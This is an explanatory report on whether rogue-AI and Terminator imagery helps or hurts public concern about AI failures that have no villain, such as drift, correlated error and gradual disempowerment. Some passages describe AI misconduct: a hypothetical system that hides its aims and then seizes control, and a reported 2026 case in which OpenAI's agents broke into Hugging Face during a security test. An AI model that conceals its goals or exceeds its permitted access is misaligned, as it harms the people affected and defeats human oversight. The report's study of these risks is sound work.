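# Does rogue-AI imagery help or hurt attention to AI failures that have no villain?

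## What counts as rogue-AI framing and what counts as agentless failure

Rogue-AI imagery depicts an artificial intelligence (AI) that turns on the people who made it. Film-makers use it, and so do some researchers and campaigners who warn the public about real AI systems. Other warnings concern serious harm that nobody plans, such as thousands of automated decisions that go wrong in the same way, or a society that slowly loses its say over institutions it has automated. Judging whether the imagery helps or hurts attention to such harm takes evidence, but we first need to tell the two kinds of warning apart. They can look alike because writers can describe the same danger, that humans lose control of their own future, in either form.

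In a rogue-AI story, a laboratory builds a system that outperforms the best people at science, strategy and persuasion, and that makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, begins its argument with these two properties, advanced capability and agentic planning. The system's objectives conflict with what people want. Money, computers and influence would help it reach almost any objective, so it conceals its aims until it is strong enough and then, on a particular day, seizes control from humans.

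*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure with no villain and no single day on which AI takes over. Firms hand hiring, purchasing and investment to AI because rivals that do so grow faster. Governments automate their tax offices, police and courts. People take their news, advice and even company from AI. Every system does what its operator asked. People still vote and shop, but doing so no longer changes much. The paper contrasts this scenario with the abrupt takeover that most writing on AI risk had assumed.

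### Rogue agents and extinction are different things

Rogue-AI framing presents AI danger as an AI system pursuing its own ends against human wishes. Terminator-style imagery is rogue-AI framing that uses film images such as killer robots, a machine uprising, or Skynet, the military computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* series. Carlsmith's argument uses rogue-AI framing but not Terminator-style imagery, since it doesn't require robots or hatred. An extinction message is any message that AI could end humanity, whether or not it involves a rogue agent.

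People often treat the three as one, but they can easily occur separately. Kulveit and colleagues think their slow scenario could end in human extinction, because people who no longer command land, energy or food may not survive, but they say it needs no "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) includes among its catastrophic risks that people might use AI to engineer new pandemics, in which case the villain is human. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers against its operators' wishes is a rogue agent, even though nobody's survival is at stake.

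*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates what starts a catastrophe from how it ends. The possible beginnings include a misaligned autonomous system (one whose objectives differ from those its designers meant), harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive pressure to deploy. The endings are extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence. Evidence for one link in such a chain does not support the others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) scores each risk on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether a human or an AI causes it, and whether one agent or many are involved. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. So a pollster who asks only about "extinction from AI" can't tell whether respondents imagined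 a robot army, a laboratory-made virus or a slow decline.

### Three failures that nobody intends

An agentless failure is serious harm from AI that no single person or machine intends or directs. People make decisions at every step, and may deserve blame for some of them, but nobody chooses the outcome. Chin draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor faults in a complex, tightly coupled system can interact and cause a disaster even when its parts appear to work as intended.

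#### Drift

In drift, a system or the practice around it slowly departs from what people intended, though no single step looks like a failure. Drift tends to happen when people compare each change with the previous state rather than the original purpose, or when a system's outputs feed back into its inputs.

Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, is a case from actual deployment. In early 2023 it sometimes slipped into a character that called itself Sydney, which was moody, defensive about its identity and at times hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the posts and articles became part of the text that developers use to train new models. Kulveit and colleagues report that later models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, fall into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting, and that vendors now usually modify their public products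 to prevent it. Each step was an ordinary thing to do, but together they turned one product's quirk into a problem that other firms had to suppress.

The example is imperfect. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small, and the first outbursts looked like failures to everyone who saw them, so only the later spread fits the definition well. A storyteller could also frame the case either way, since a hostile chatbot with its own name can be presented as a rogue machine if the story leaves out the training data.

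#### Correlated error

Correlated error occurs when many AI systems make the same mistake at once because they share data, models or methods. Suppose five employers screen job applicants with AI, and each screener wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the screeners err independently, all five reject the same good applicant in one case out of 100,000 (0.1⁵). If the screeners are identical, they all reject the same 10%, which is 10,000 out of 100,000.

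There are 50,000 wrongful rejections in both cases, and each employer's error rate stays at 10%. An employer who audited only its own screener would see no difference between the two cases.

Real systems fall somewhere between independence and identity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured where, for the text-generating systems that underlie chatbots. For each pair of models they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

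| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when the analysis allowed for shared developers and designs, so buying a better model from a different supplier may not add much independence. Some of the agreement could be unrelated to what the models share, because the measure treats all wrong answers alike, and capable models will tend to pick the same wrong option when it is very tempting.

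The same researchers simulated a job market with real résumés, in which every firm interviews its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm drew its own language model at random, around 20% got none. Not all of those exclusions were mistakes, since some résumés suit a job badly. But in a version where each firm fills a single post, the applicants who found work got employers they liked better when all firms used one model, because candidates whom every firm wants can choose among them.

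Newer work finds correlated errors among AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. In a set of ten judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for *n* correlated votes, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), gives the same figure. In up to 28% of their comparisons, an analysis that ignored the shared errors would have found one system significantly better when the corrected analysis did not. Mixing types of judge may not fix this, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automated grader, though its data can't establish the cause.

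Even a correlation as low as 0.21 can greatly increase the number of good applicants rejected by every screener. If the five screeners in the hiring example all share one verdict in 21% of cases and otherwise err independently, all five reject about 2,100 of the 100,000 good applicants, compared with one under full independence. The number is only an illustration, because other patterns of sharing with the same average correlation would give other totals.

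#### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their functions step by step. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve human wants fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep them in line by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also, less visibly, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
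3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one spreads. A company can turn economic power into political power, and use that to gain more economic power.
6. If all of them slip together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps unable to secure their own survival.

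The argument depends mostly on the second step. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so for now people do most of the producing and buying. States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The nearest thing to a test is the "rentier state", which gets its money from oil or similar sources. Because it needs its citizens less, it tends to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to behave similarly.

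Competition is supposed to drive the process even if many people dislike it, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that does not. Remedies may also shift the problem elsewhere. If governments tax AI profits and distribute the money, for example, citizens keep an income but depend on a state that no longer needs them. This argument rests on incentives and historical analogy, and nobody has yet measured such a loss of influence across a whole society. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats society as passive, leaving little room for the conflict, organised resistance and differences between countries that have redirected earlier technologies.

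Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions will not be enough, because people could gradually lose influence even if every system behaved as intended. If they are even partly right, a government alarmed by rogue machines might fund containment and tests for deception but largely neglect dependence on AI. This report calls it remedy mismatch when concern about AI leads to policies that suit a rogue agent but do little about agentless failure.

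### Do models fail like schemers or like accidents?

Drift, correlated error and gradual disempowerment are failures of many systems and people together. There is a separate question about single models, which is whether they go wrong by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, as the rogue story requires, or by blundering. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, several of them connected with the AI company Anthropic, tried to measure it with a standard tool from statistics:

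error = bias² + variance

When a model answers the same question many times, bias is the distance between its typical answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, for a model that picks the same wrong option every time, to 1, for a model whose errors come entirely from variance.

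The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to AI risk. In most tests, they took at least 30 samples per question. In every setting, the share of a model's error that came from scatter grew as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, which could explain this by itself, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less coherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

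Averaging several attempts reduced the variation in results, but actions such as sending a payment or deleting a file cannot always be undone and repeated to get an average. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

That conclusion drew quick objections. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that the technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and that the experiments could not have justified conclusions about future alignment, whatever their results. Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments leave the conclusion underdetermined. A third critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the basic finding but argues that the single measure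 combines at least three different faults.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the study's most serious limit. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives matched what people wanted. They worry that bias would come to dominate if developers trained a model towards the wrong objective, which is close to what people who fear a rogue AI have in mind. The study is decent evidence against assuming that a capable model's mistakes will add up to a plan, but weak evidence about a model with a badly chosen goal.

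Scatter is also not the same as agentless failure. If every screening model wrongly rejects the same applicant on every run, the error is perfectly coherent by this measure, even though no person or AI is scheming.

### The agent and the date

Whether a rogue agent causes a harm is a separate question from whether the harm is present or future. There are examples of all four combinations.

| | Present | Future |
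|---|---|---|
| **Rogue agent** | OpenAI's agents breaking into the company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026 | A system that conceals its aims and then seizes control |
| **Agentless** | AI judges that repeat one another's mistakes, so that ten are worth about 3.5 | Gradual disempowerment |

Human misuse fits neither row, because it has an intending agent who is not a machine.

Researchers who study public opinion have seldom compared messages about rogue AI with messages about agentless failure. Most have compared extinction messages with messages about harms that people already attribute to AI, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. These messages differ in when the harm happens and how severe it is, and they may also differ in whether an agent causes it. Any of these differences could explain why readers of the extinction message end up more or less worried. To isolate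 the agent's effect, a researcher would have to hold the date and severity fixed, for example by showing one group a future in which a machine seizes control and another group a future in which people gradually lose control.

Present harms are also a poor stand-in for agentless failure. Misinformation often has an author who means to deceive, and a manager decides on a layoff. Even if a study found that extinction messages leave concern about bias and misinformation intact, the same might not hold for correlated error, which is unfamiliar to most people and much harder to picture.

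A framing effect is a change in people's judgement that comes from how a matter is presented rather than from new facts about it. A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a text or question and compares their answers, so any difference beyond chance comes from the version they saw. Stories of takeover and slow disempowerment differ in their claims as well as their presentation, so an experiment that compares them measures more than framing in the strict sense.

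The first question is whether rogue-AI framing, particularly Terminator-style imagery, raises concern about AI or invites people to dismiss the danger as science fiction. The second is whether it crowds out concern about drift, correlated error and gradual disempowerment. Crowding out is absolute if hearing about a rogue machine reduces concern about those failures, and relative if it reduces only their share of total concern or attention. The framing could also have the opposite effect, called carry-over, in which someone frightened by a machine villain starts to worry about AI in general, including failures that have no villain.

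## The argument over whether Terminator comparisons warn people or put them off

In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper discussed AI risk on the podcast *The Weeds*. The host, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked her whether that was for real. Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like the film. She thought such stories had damaged work on the problem, because people who picture gun-carrying robots that hate humanity will find the whole idea ridiculous. The comparison is still in use. Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'*, published in October 2026, uses the film's title as a name for the possibility that AI wipes out humanity.

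### The case for answering yes

skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk post), thought Piper should have said yes. The argument rests on two statements: people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Together they make *Terminator* a plausible story, and they are also the reason to worry about real systems. So a listener who asks about Skynet already has roughly the right idea, and an expert who says it's nothing like that leaves them feeling stupid and unsure.

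Most of the post answers objections. Piper and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI danger, both make the common objection that film robots hate people for no reason, whereas a real AI would attack people only because they were in its way. Carlsmith's argument relies on the same idea, which researchers call instrumental convergence. skluug replies that the critics have misremembered the plot. In the first film, Skynet attacks because it classifies all people as a threat, and in the second because its operators try to shut it down. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on its crew for much the same reason. The critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine calls humanity a plague.

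Critics object that *Terminator* involves time travel, but skluug replies that nobody who asks about the film is asking about that. Critics also point out that the machines in the films aren't especially clever and that humans have a fair chance against them. On those points, skluug says, real AI risk is "worse than Terminator".

The comparison is harder to defend to people who expect a different kind of disaster. The journalist Dylan Matthews had written, based on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that AI disaster wouldn't look like *Terminator* but would be creepier. skluug argues that Matthews misread one of them. Matthews thought its AIs would seek influence by persuading people, but Christiano had explained that he also meant influence over resources, including control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". Christiano thought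 Matthews had done better with the other scenario, which also suited the article's theme. So the reply defends the comparison only where AI systems seize power, and not for gradual disempowerment, which has no villain like Skynet.

The last objection is that the comparison makes the speaker sound crazy. skluug suspects that this is the real motive behind most of the other objections, and calls it "fundamentally dishonest" because a speaker should first ask whether the comparison is true. skluug also calls it short-sighted. People find the film silly largely because it shows an AI exterminating humanity, so an advocate who denies the resemblance and then describes the same thing will seem confused or evasive.

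The post cites one precedent, the philosopher Toby Ord's account of how political support for asteroid defence grew after a comet hit Jupiter and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out. But the comet was real and in the news, so it's hard to tell how much the films added. Ord also wasn't optimistic that the success could be repeated with other risks.

After commenters pushed back, the author conceded in a follow-up that the charge of dishonesty had been too idealistic. Whether one thing is "like" another is subjective, and warnings about AI often reach busy people who decide very quickly whether to hear the argument. One commenter expected machine-learning engineers and policy staff especially to be put off, and thought they might assume the speaker had got the worry from a film. The author also accepted that "AI risk" was too broad a label for a post that covered only extinction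 from misaligned AI and ignored mass surveillance and biased algorithms.

The biggest omission was the robots, because someone who hears "yes, like *Terminator*" will probably remember a humanoid robot trampling on skulls, while the author would rather they pictured researchers working on a technical problem. The films also consist mostly of fights that humans can win.

The author still thought that a bad picture was better than none. Piper had suggested comparing AI risk to the cigarette company Philip Morris, but the author doubted that listeners would remember this. (A tobacco company is a human villain, so neither comparison suits a failure that nobody intends.) The author also argued that if the problem needs heavy public funding, the average voter will have to understand it. The author admitted that these claims about what audiences remember and will pay for were speculation.

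In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias defends only the comparison with Skynet, which mostly stays off screen. He concedes that most people remember Arnold Schwarzenegger as an android who gets into fights, and says that anyone who thinks he is worried about that will "understandably think I'm an idiot". He suggests that when a stranger making small talk asks whether AI safety work is about *Terminator*, the researcher should say "Basically!", immediately set the androids aside, and explain that a system built to defend a country might decide that humanity is the threat.

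Yglesias also likes the politics of the films. Sarah Connor tries to stop the disaster by destroying the research behind Skynet, but rival militaries would carry on anyway, so somebody has to work out how to build a safe system. This is a sensible lesson about rogue agents, but it offers no remedy for a society that comes to depend too heavily on systems that work as designed. He sees an advantage in how his script separates concern about rogue AI from algorithmic bias and lost jobs. That probably makes the conversation clearer, but listeners also learn to treat those harms as a different subject.

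### The case for answering no

The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote dismissively that people in AI safety seemed to divide into those with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and those who "saw Terminator too many times". Drezner, who studies international relations, replied in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He attributed such comparisons to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. History has very few examples of a new technology threatening everyone, so experts and laypeople alike turn to fiction. Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, had referred to *Jurassic Park* in a *Financial Times* essay, for example. Drezner was only surprised that people didn't mention *Terminator* more often.

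His answer explains why people use the comparison, but not whether they are right to worry. If a film makes a danger come to mind easily, that ease isn't evidence that the danger is real, and to that extent Green has a point. But people can also pick up a sound idea from a film. Finding out whether the danger is real requires looking at AI systems.

Some AI researchers had the opposite objection to Piper's, that the films frightened people too much. BBC News' *Why Terminator* collected their complaints when *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened in 2019. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that the films didn't match how researchers build AI systems, and that he would rather people worried about inequality, surveillance and war. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "That's not going to happen."

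Yglesias mischievously concluded that if the Terminator films annoy complacent researchers, people who want the public to worry should embrace them. His argument works only if the researchers were right about the films' effect on the public, and they seem to have had no better evidence than Piper did.

Terminator pictures in news stories annoy people on both sides of the argument over AI risk. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* quotes Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, as saying that press pictures had been "always Terminator, 100 percent", but that the habit was fading. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks LeCun doubts, told Hilden in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that every article about the institute's early work on AI "had a Terminator in it". The pictures returned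 in 2022, when a Google employee claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022) complains that they distract the public and distort its view of the research.

Replacing human illustrators with software may not help. AI as Normal Technology's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* reports that, in a test of the text-to-image program Stable Diffusion, over 90% of the pictures of AI contained humanoids.

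These complaints are good evidence of what editors printed and how researchers felt about it, but not of what readers took from the pictures. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, told BBC News that journalists should show the cubicles where people develop AI. The same article ends with the question of whether its readers would have clicked without a killer robot photo. That question is fair because a misleading picture may still bring people to an accurate article.

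Another worry concerns people who take the films seriously. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reynolds (2023) first quotes the AI bias researcher Timnit Gebru as saying that pop culture has "huge power to shape peoples' thinking", then looks for that influence in the American defence establishment. In 2016 General Paul Selva, the country's second-highest military officer, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He asked what happens when a lethal machine has AI, and how anyone would know what was in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, wondered how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators".

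Reynolds thinks that such talk can feed an arms race, because no side wants to be the one without Terminator-like weapons. He also thinks it can draw attention away from duller uses of AI, such as software that sorts data for choosing targets. The quotations show that officials used the films to explain their worries, but not that they neglected the duller uses. By Reynolds's own account, the Defense Department was busy with data-processing projects. If the imagery distracted anyone from those projects, it was more likely the public. Targeting software is also not an agentless failure in itself, because somebody chooses to use it, but a command that relied on it for years could gradually check its suggestions less.

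### Three claims inside one complaint

Everyone on this side could agree that *Terminator* gives people the wrong idea about AI, but they would mean different things. Some mean that the image is inaccurate, some that it makes the speaker less credible, and some that it makes the listener less worried. Any of these can be true without the others. Grefenstette, for example, thought the image was inaccurate but made people more worried.

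One objection to Terminator comparisons is that the image is inaccurate. Anyone can check this by comparing the plot with what researchers fear, and skluug makes a good case about Skynet's motives. But that comparison doesn't show what audiences remember of the plot. A researcher could test this by giving people the same article with either a Terminator still or a photograph of an office, then asking whether they think the danger requires robots, hatred or consciousness.

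The same disagreement arose over a real event, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who said that the agent had cheated to do what it was asked and had "not gone rogue". The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026) describes similar behaviour but adds that science fiction has long imagined machines that become dangerous by relentlessly pursuing their objectives. The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as a rogue AI, much as Piper and skluug did.

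To test whether a Terminator comparison makes a speaker less credible, researchers would need to randomly assign listeners to hear the same person give the same warning with or without the comparison, then ask them how expert, honest and sensible that person seemed. Piper's case calls for another version of the test, since she didn't bring up the film and could only decide how to answer. Engineers, officials and the general public would need separate tests because the commenters argued that these groups react differently.

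In 2026 many attacks on people who warn about AI have had little to do with films. In WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out that frightening stories suit a company that needs to raise money. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink", arguing that talk about what a machine might decide takes attention from what its makers are doing now. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* calls warnings of extinction "laughable on their face" and jokes that Autocorrect will not be exterminating anybody. Campaigners who stopped mentioning *Terminator* would still face these attacks, which gives some support to skluug's view that denying the resemblance is short-sighted.

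**The listener worries less.** Testing this requires the same experiment with questions about worry and support for action. It also requires a group that hears no warning, because a warning that mentions *Terminator* might work less well than a plain one and still leave people more worried than they were before.

Examples of ridicule can't settle whether Terminator comparisons warn people or put them off. In *Domination*, Butterick quotes a US congressman who defended light regulation by saying that AI's harms don't include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". The image was clearly useful to him, but he may never have been worried about AI, and he could have brought up robots without a campaigner mentioning them first. Surveys that ask people why they reject extinction risk can't settle it either, because someone can cite science fiction after rejecting the idea for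 other reasons. Focus groups show how people react to film references in conversation, but they are too small to measure how often a reference changes someone's mind.

### How one image could have both effects

Drezner's use of the availability heuristic suggests that a film could raise worry about a danger by making it easy to picture. But people may also think of the danger as fiction because they picture it from a film. Advocates of military AI have faced the same problem. Reynolds recounts that John Shanahan, an Air Force general, told Congress that people had to believe the technology was "real and not just science fiction".

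Both could happen in one listener, but their strength should depend on what the listener already believes:

| | People who already worry | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger becomes easy to picture** | An abstract worry starts to feel real | A danger they had never considered becomes thinkable |
| **The danger goes under fiction** | Little change in worry, as they have other reasons for it | They have a ready excuse to stop listening |

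If both mechanisms are at work, the comparison should help most with people who accept the argument without feeling it, and its effect on unworried people could go either way. That makes averages misleading. If half an audience gained one point on a ten-point scale of worry and the other half lost one, the average would stay the same, and a study that reported only the average would show no effect. Researchers would have to measure worry beforehand and report the groups separately.

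The Terminator film is also four decades old, so most people already know its imagery. Another reminder may not make the danger any easier to imagine, but it can still remind them that the story is made up. On the other hand, a person who regularly explains AI risk told skluug that the comparison made the danger feel scarier and more real to listeners, and that they had little trouble setting the robots aside when he immediately pointed out the differences. This is one person's impression of his own conversations, but it suggests that a comparison like the one in Yglesias's script could work better than a Terminator still shown without explanation.

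### Who changed their mind in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 gave people a real event to picture. WTOP News' *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an Associated Press article about the Hugging Face attack, opens with a joke that the Terminator director James Cameron did warn us. It then says that the films' Skynet is not at hand, but that the questions the films raised are "more relevant than ever". The computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?*, cites the joke as an example of coverage that made the event seem unnerving.

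In 2019 Bengio told the BBC that super-intelligent AI was very far off. He has since changed his mind about the danger, and in September 2026 he said that humanity was "losing control" of the technology. In that interview, carried in The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*, he described dangers including agents that break into companies, AI that manipulates voters and, as an extreme, the destruction of humanity. He was not endorsing the film comparison, which he had also criticised on other grounds. However, the web page title for BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) comes close to that comparison with the words "fears robot mutiny".

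*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, by someone who makes videos for an AI safety organisation, describes a clearer change. The writer had accepted for years that AI was risky, but had scoffed at the idea that a system might escape during a laboratory test. After reading about the Hugging Face attack, the writer said that "nascent skynet level" behaviour had actually happened, and that the vividness of the incident had removed an emotional buffer.

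This fits the prediction in the first row of the table for someone who already worries. But it is only one case, and the vivid event was a real attack that nobody could dismiss as fiction, so it provides little evidence about whether a film would have worked. A real event doesn't persuade everyone either, since Defector's jokes about Autocorrect came two months after the attack.

The same writer used to expect AI to cause harm through job losses, surveillance and a destabilised economy, but now thinks serious loss of control is the default. In the post, the writer doesn't mention caring any less about the earlier harms, but now ranks rogue AI above them.

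## How worry about one danger could lower or raise worry about another

Someone who comes to rank rogue AI above job losses, as the video-maker did, may still worry about job losses as much as before. Critics of extinction warnings, however, say that talk of a machine takeover draws worry, press coverage and money away from harms that AI already causes. People usually call this the distraction argument.

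### The distraction argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had worked at Google, began publicly warning about the technology. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and deal with today's problems instead.

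In June an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It compared such warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports a similar complaint from academic ethicists, who blame journalists as well as industry leaders.

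*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotyped camps, "Ethics" and "Alignment", that argue partly about money and people. Ethics complains that Alignment recruits more students, places more sympathisers in influential posts and pulls in funding that could go to people whom AI is hurting now. Some in Alignment deny that any such imbalance exists.

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 academics who work on AI and its future. The interviewers asked which stories about AI were common and which were missing. The interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that it drew attention away from other things. One praised the "wonderful stories" in popular books about it and said they make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this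 "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

The same interviewee expected many stories about AI to be boring. Another mentioned AI in factories, farms and postal sorting, and said that nobody tells the story of how AI becomes part of the running of civilisation. That interviewee was talking about benefits, but the point applies at least as well to failures that have no villain. If institutions come to depend on AI, or if thousands of automated decisions share a mistake, it will probably happen in settings like these, which few stories cover.

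The interviews are good evidence of what these academics thought, but Chubb and colleagues say they did not study the stories themselves, and they did not measure whether the public had been distracted. Almost all the interviewees thought that superintelligence belonged in fiction, a judgement they gave more than two years before ChatGPT came out. An expert who thinks a danger is imaginary will naturally see any attention to it as a distraction.

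The critics were also mostly defending attention to present harms, not to failures that have no villain. An editor who took *Nature*'s advice literally might drop both killer robots and gradual disempowerment, because gradual disempowerment also lies largely in the future.

### Why not worry about both?

The philosopher Huw Price thought the *Nature* editorial was reckless. Price and Connelly replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and Price set out the case at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He begins by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Regulators will have to deal with both, and decisions about AI now may limit later choices.

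Price accepts that time and money are finite, but mainly argues that the worse a danger is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests that a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk is that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Anybody who wants to set extinction aside would therefore have to be almost certain that it won't happen, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to judge that.

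One objection is that this would let anyone stop anything by claiming a large enough harm, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the problem would matter if the probabilities were tiny, but that leading AI scientists' estimates are far from tiny.

This is a good answer to people who dismiss the danger of rogue AI. It is less useful to someone who takes that danger seriously but thinks it gets too much of the available time. It is also no reason to favour rogue AI over gradual disempowerment, because both could end in extinction and the same low threshold therefore applies to both.

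Some people who fear extinction reply, more boldly, that worries about AI usually reinforce one another, because someone who hears a new reason to fear a technology seldom worries less about the old ones. They allow for exceptions, especially in politics. If a campaigner gives five warnings, an opponent can attack the weakest and ignore the other four. Audiences also tend to focus on a single scenario, and either reject the whole subject because that scenario sounds silly or make plans that would prevent only that scenario.

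The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, once a prominent supporter of the distraction argument, has said publicly that he was wrong about it. He distinguishes between distracting individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi later tested with news headlines, and distracting the coalitions that lobby governments. He now thinks that neither has happened, and that campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

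### Does worry run out or spread?

Psychologists have two accounts of what happens when a new threat arrives, and they point in opposite directions.

One theory is that worry is limited. In 1991 Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have a limited, though renewable, capacity to absorb bad events. Elke Weber developed this idea for environmental threats as the "finite pool of worry", in which people who become more worried about one danger worry less about others. Concern about climate change fell as people began to worry about money in the 2008 recession, which seemed to support the theory. If it is right, frightening people about rogue machines should make them worry less about everything else, including AI failures that nobody intends.

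Covid-19 provided a much bigger test. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of its four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. When comparing the two threats to the world's future, 55% of respondents called climate change the bigger one and 33% called Covid the bigger one.

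What people talked about changed far more. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million British tweets. Before the pandemic 0.145% of them contained the word "climate", and from March to August 2020 only 0.064% did, a fall of more than half. This was not just a matter of Covid tweets swelling the total. Tweets with the word "covid" made up about 1.5% of the later total, so if people had simply added them to their usual output, the climate share would have slipped only to about 0.143%. (Many tweets about the pandemic will have used other words, and 2019 was an unusually busy year for climate protest, so the comparison is rough.)

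In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber herself, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about Covid also tended to become more worried about climate change. The researchers conclude that attention may be finite but "worry begets worry".

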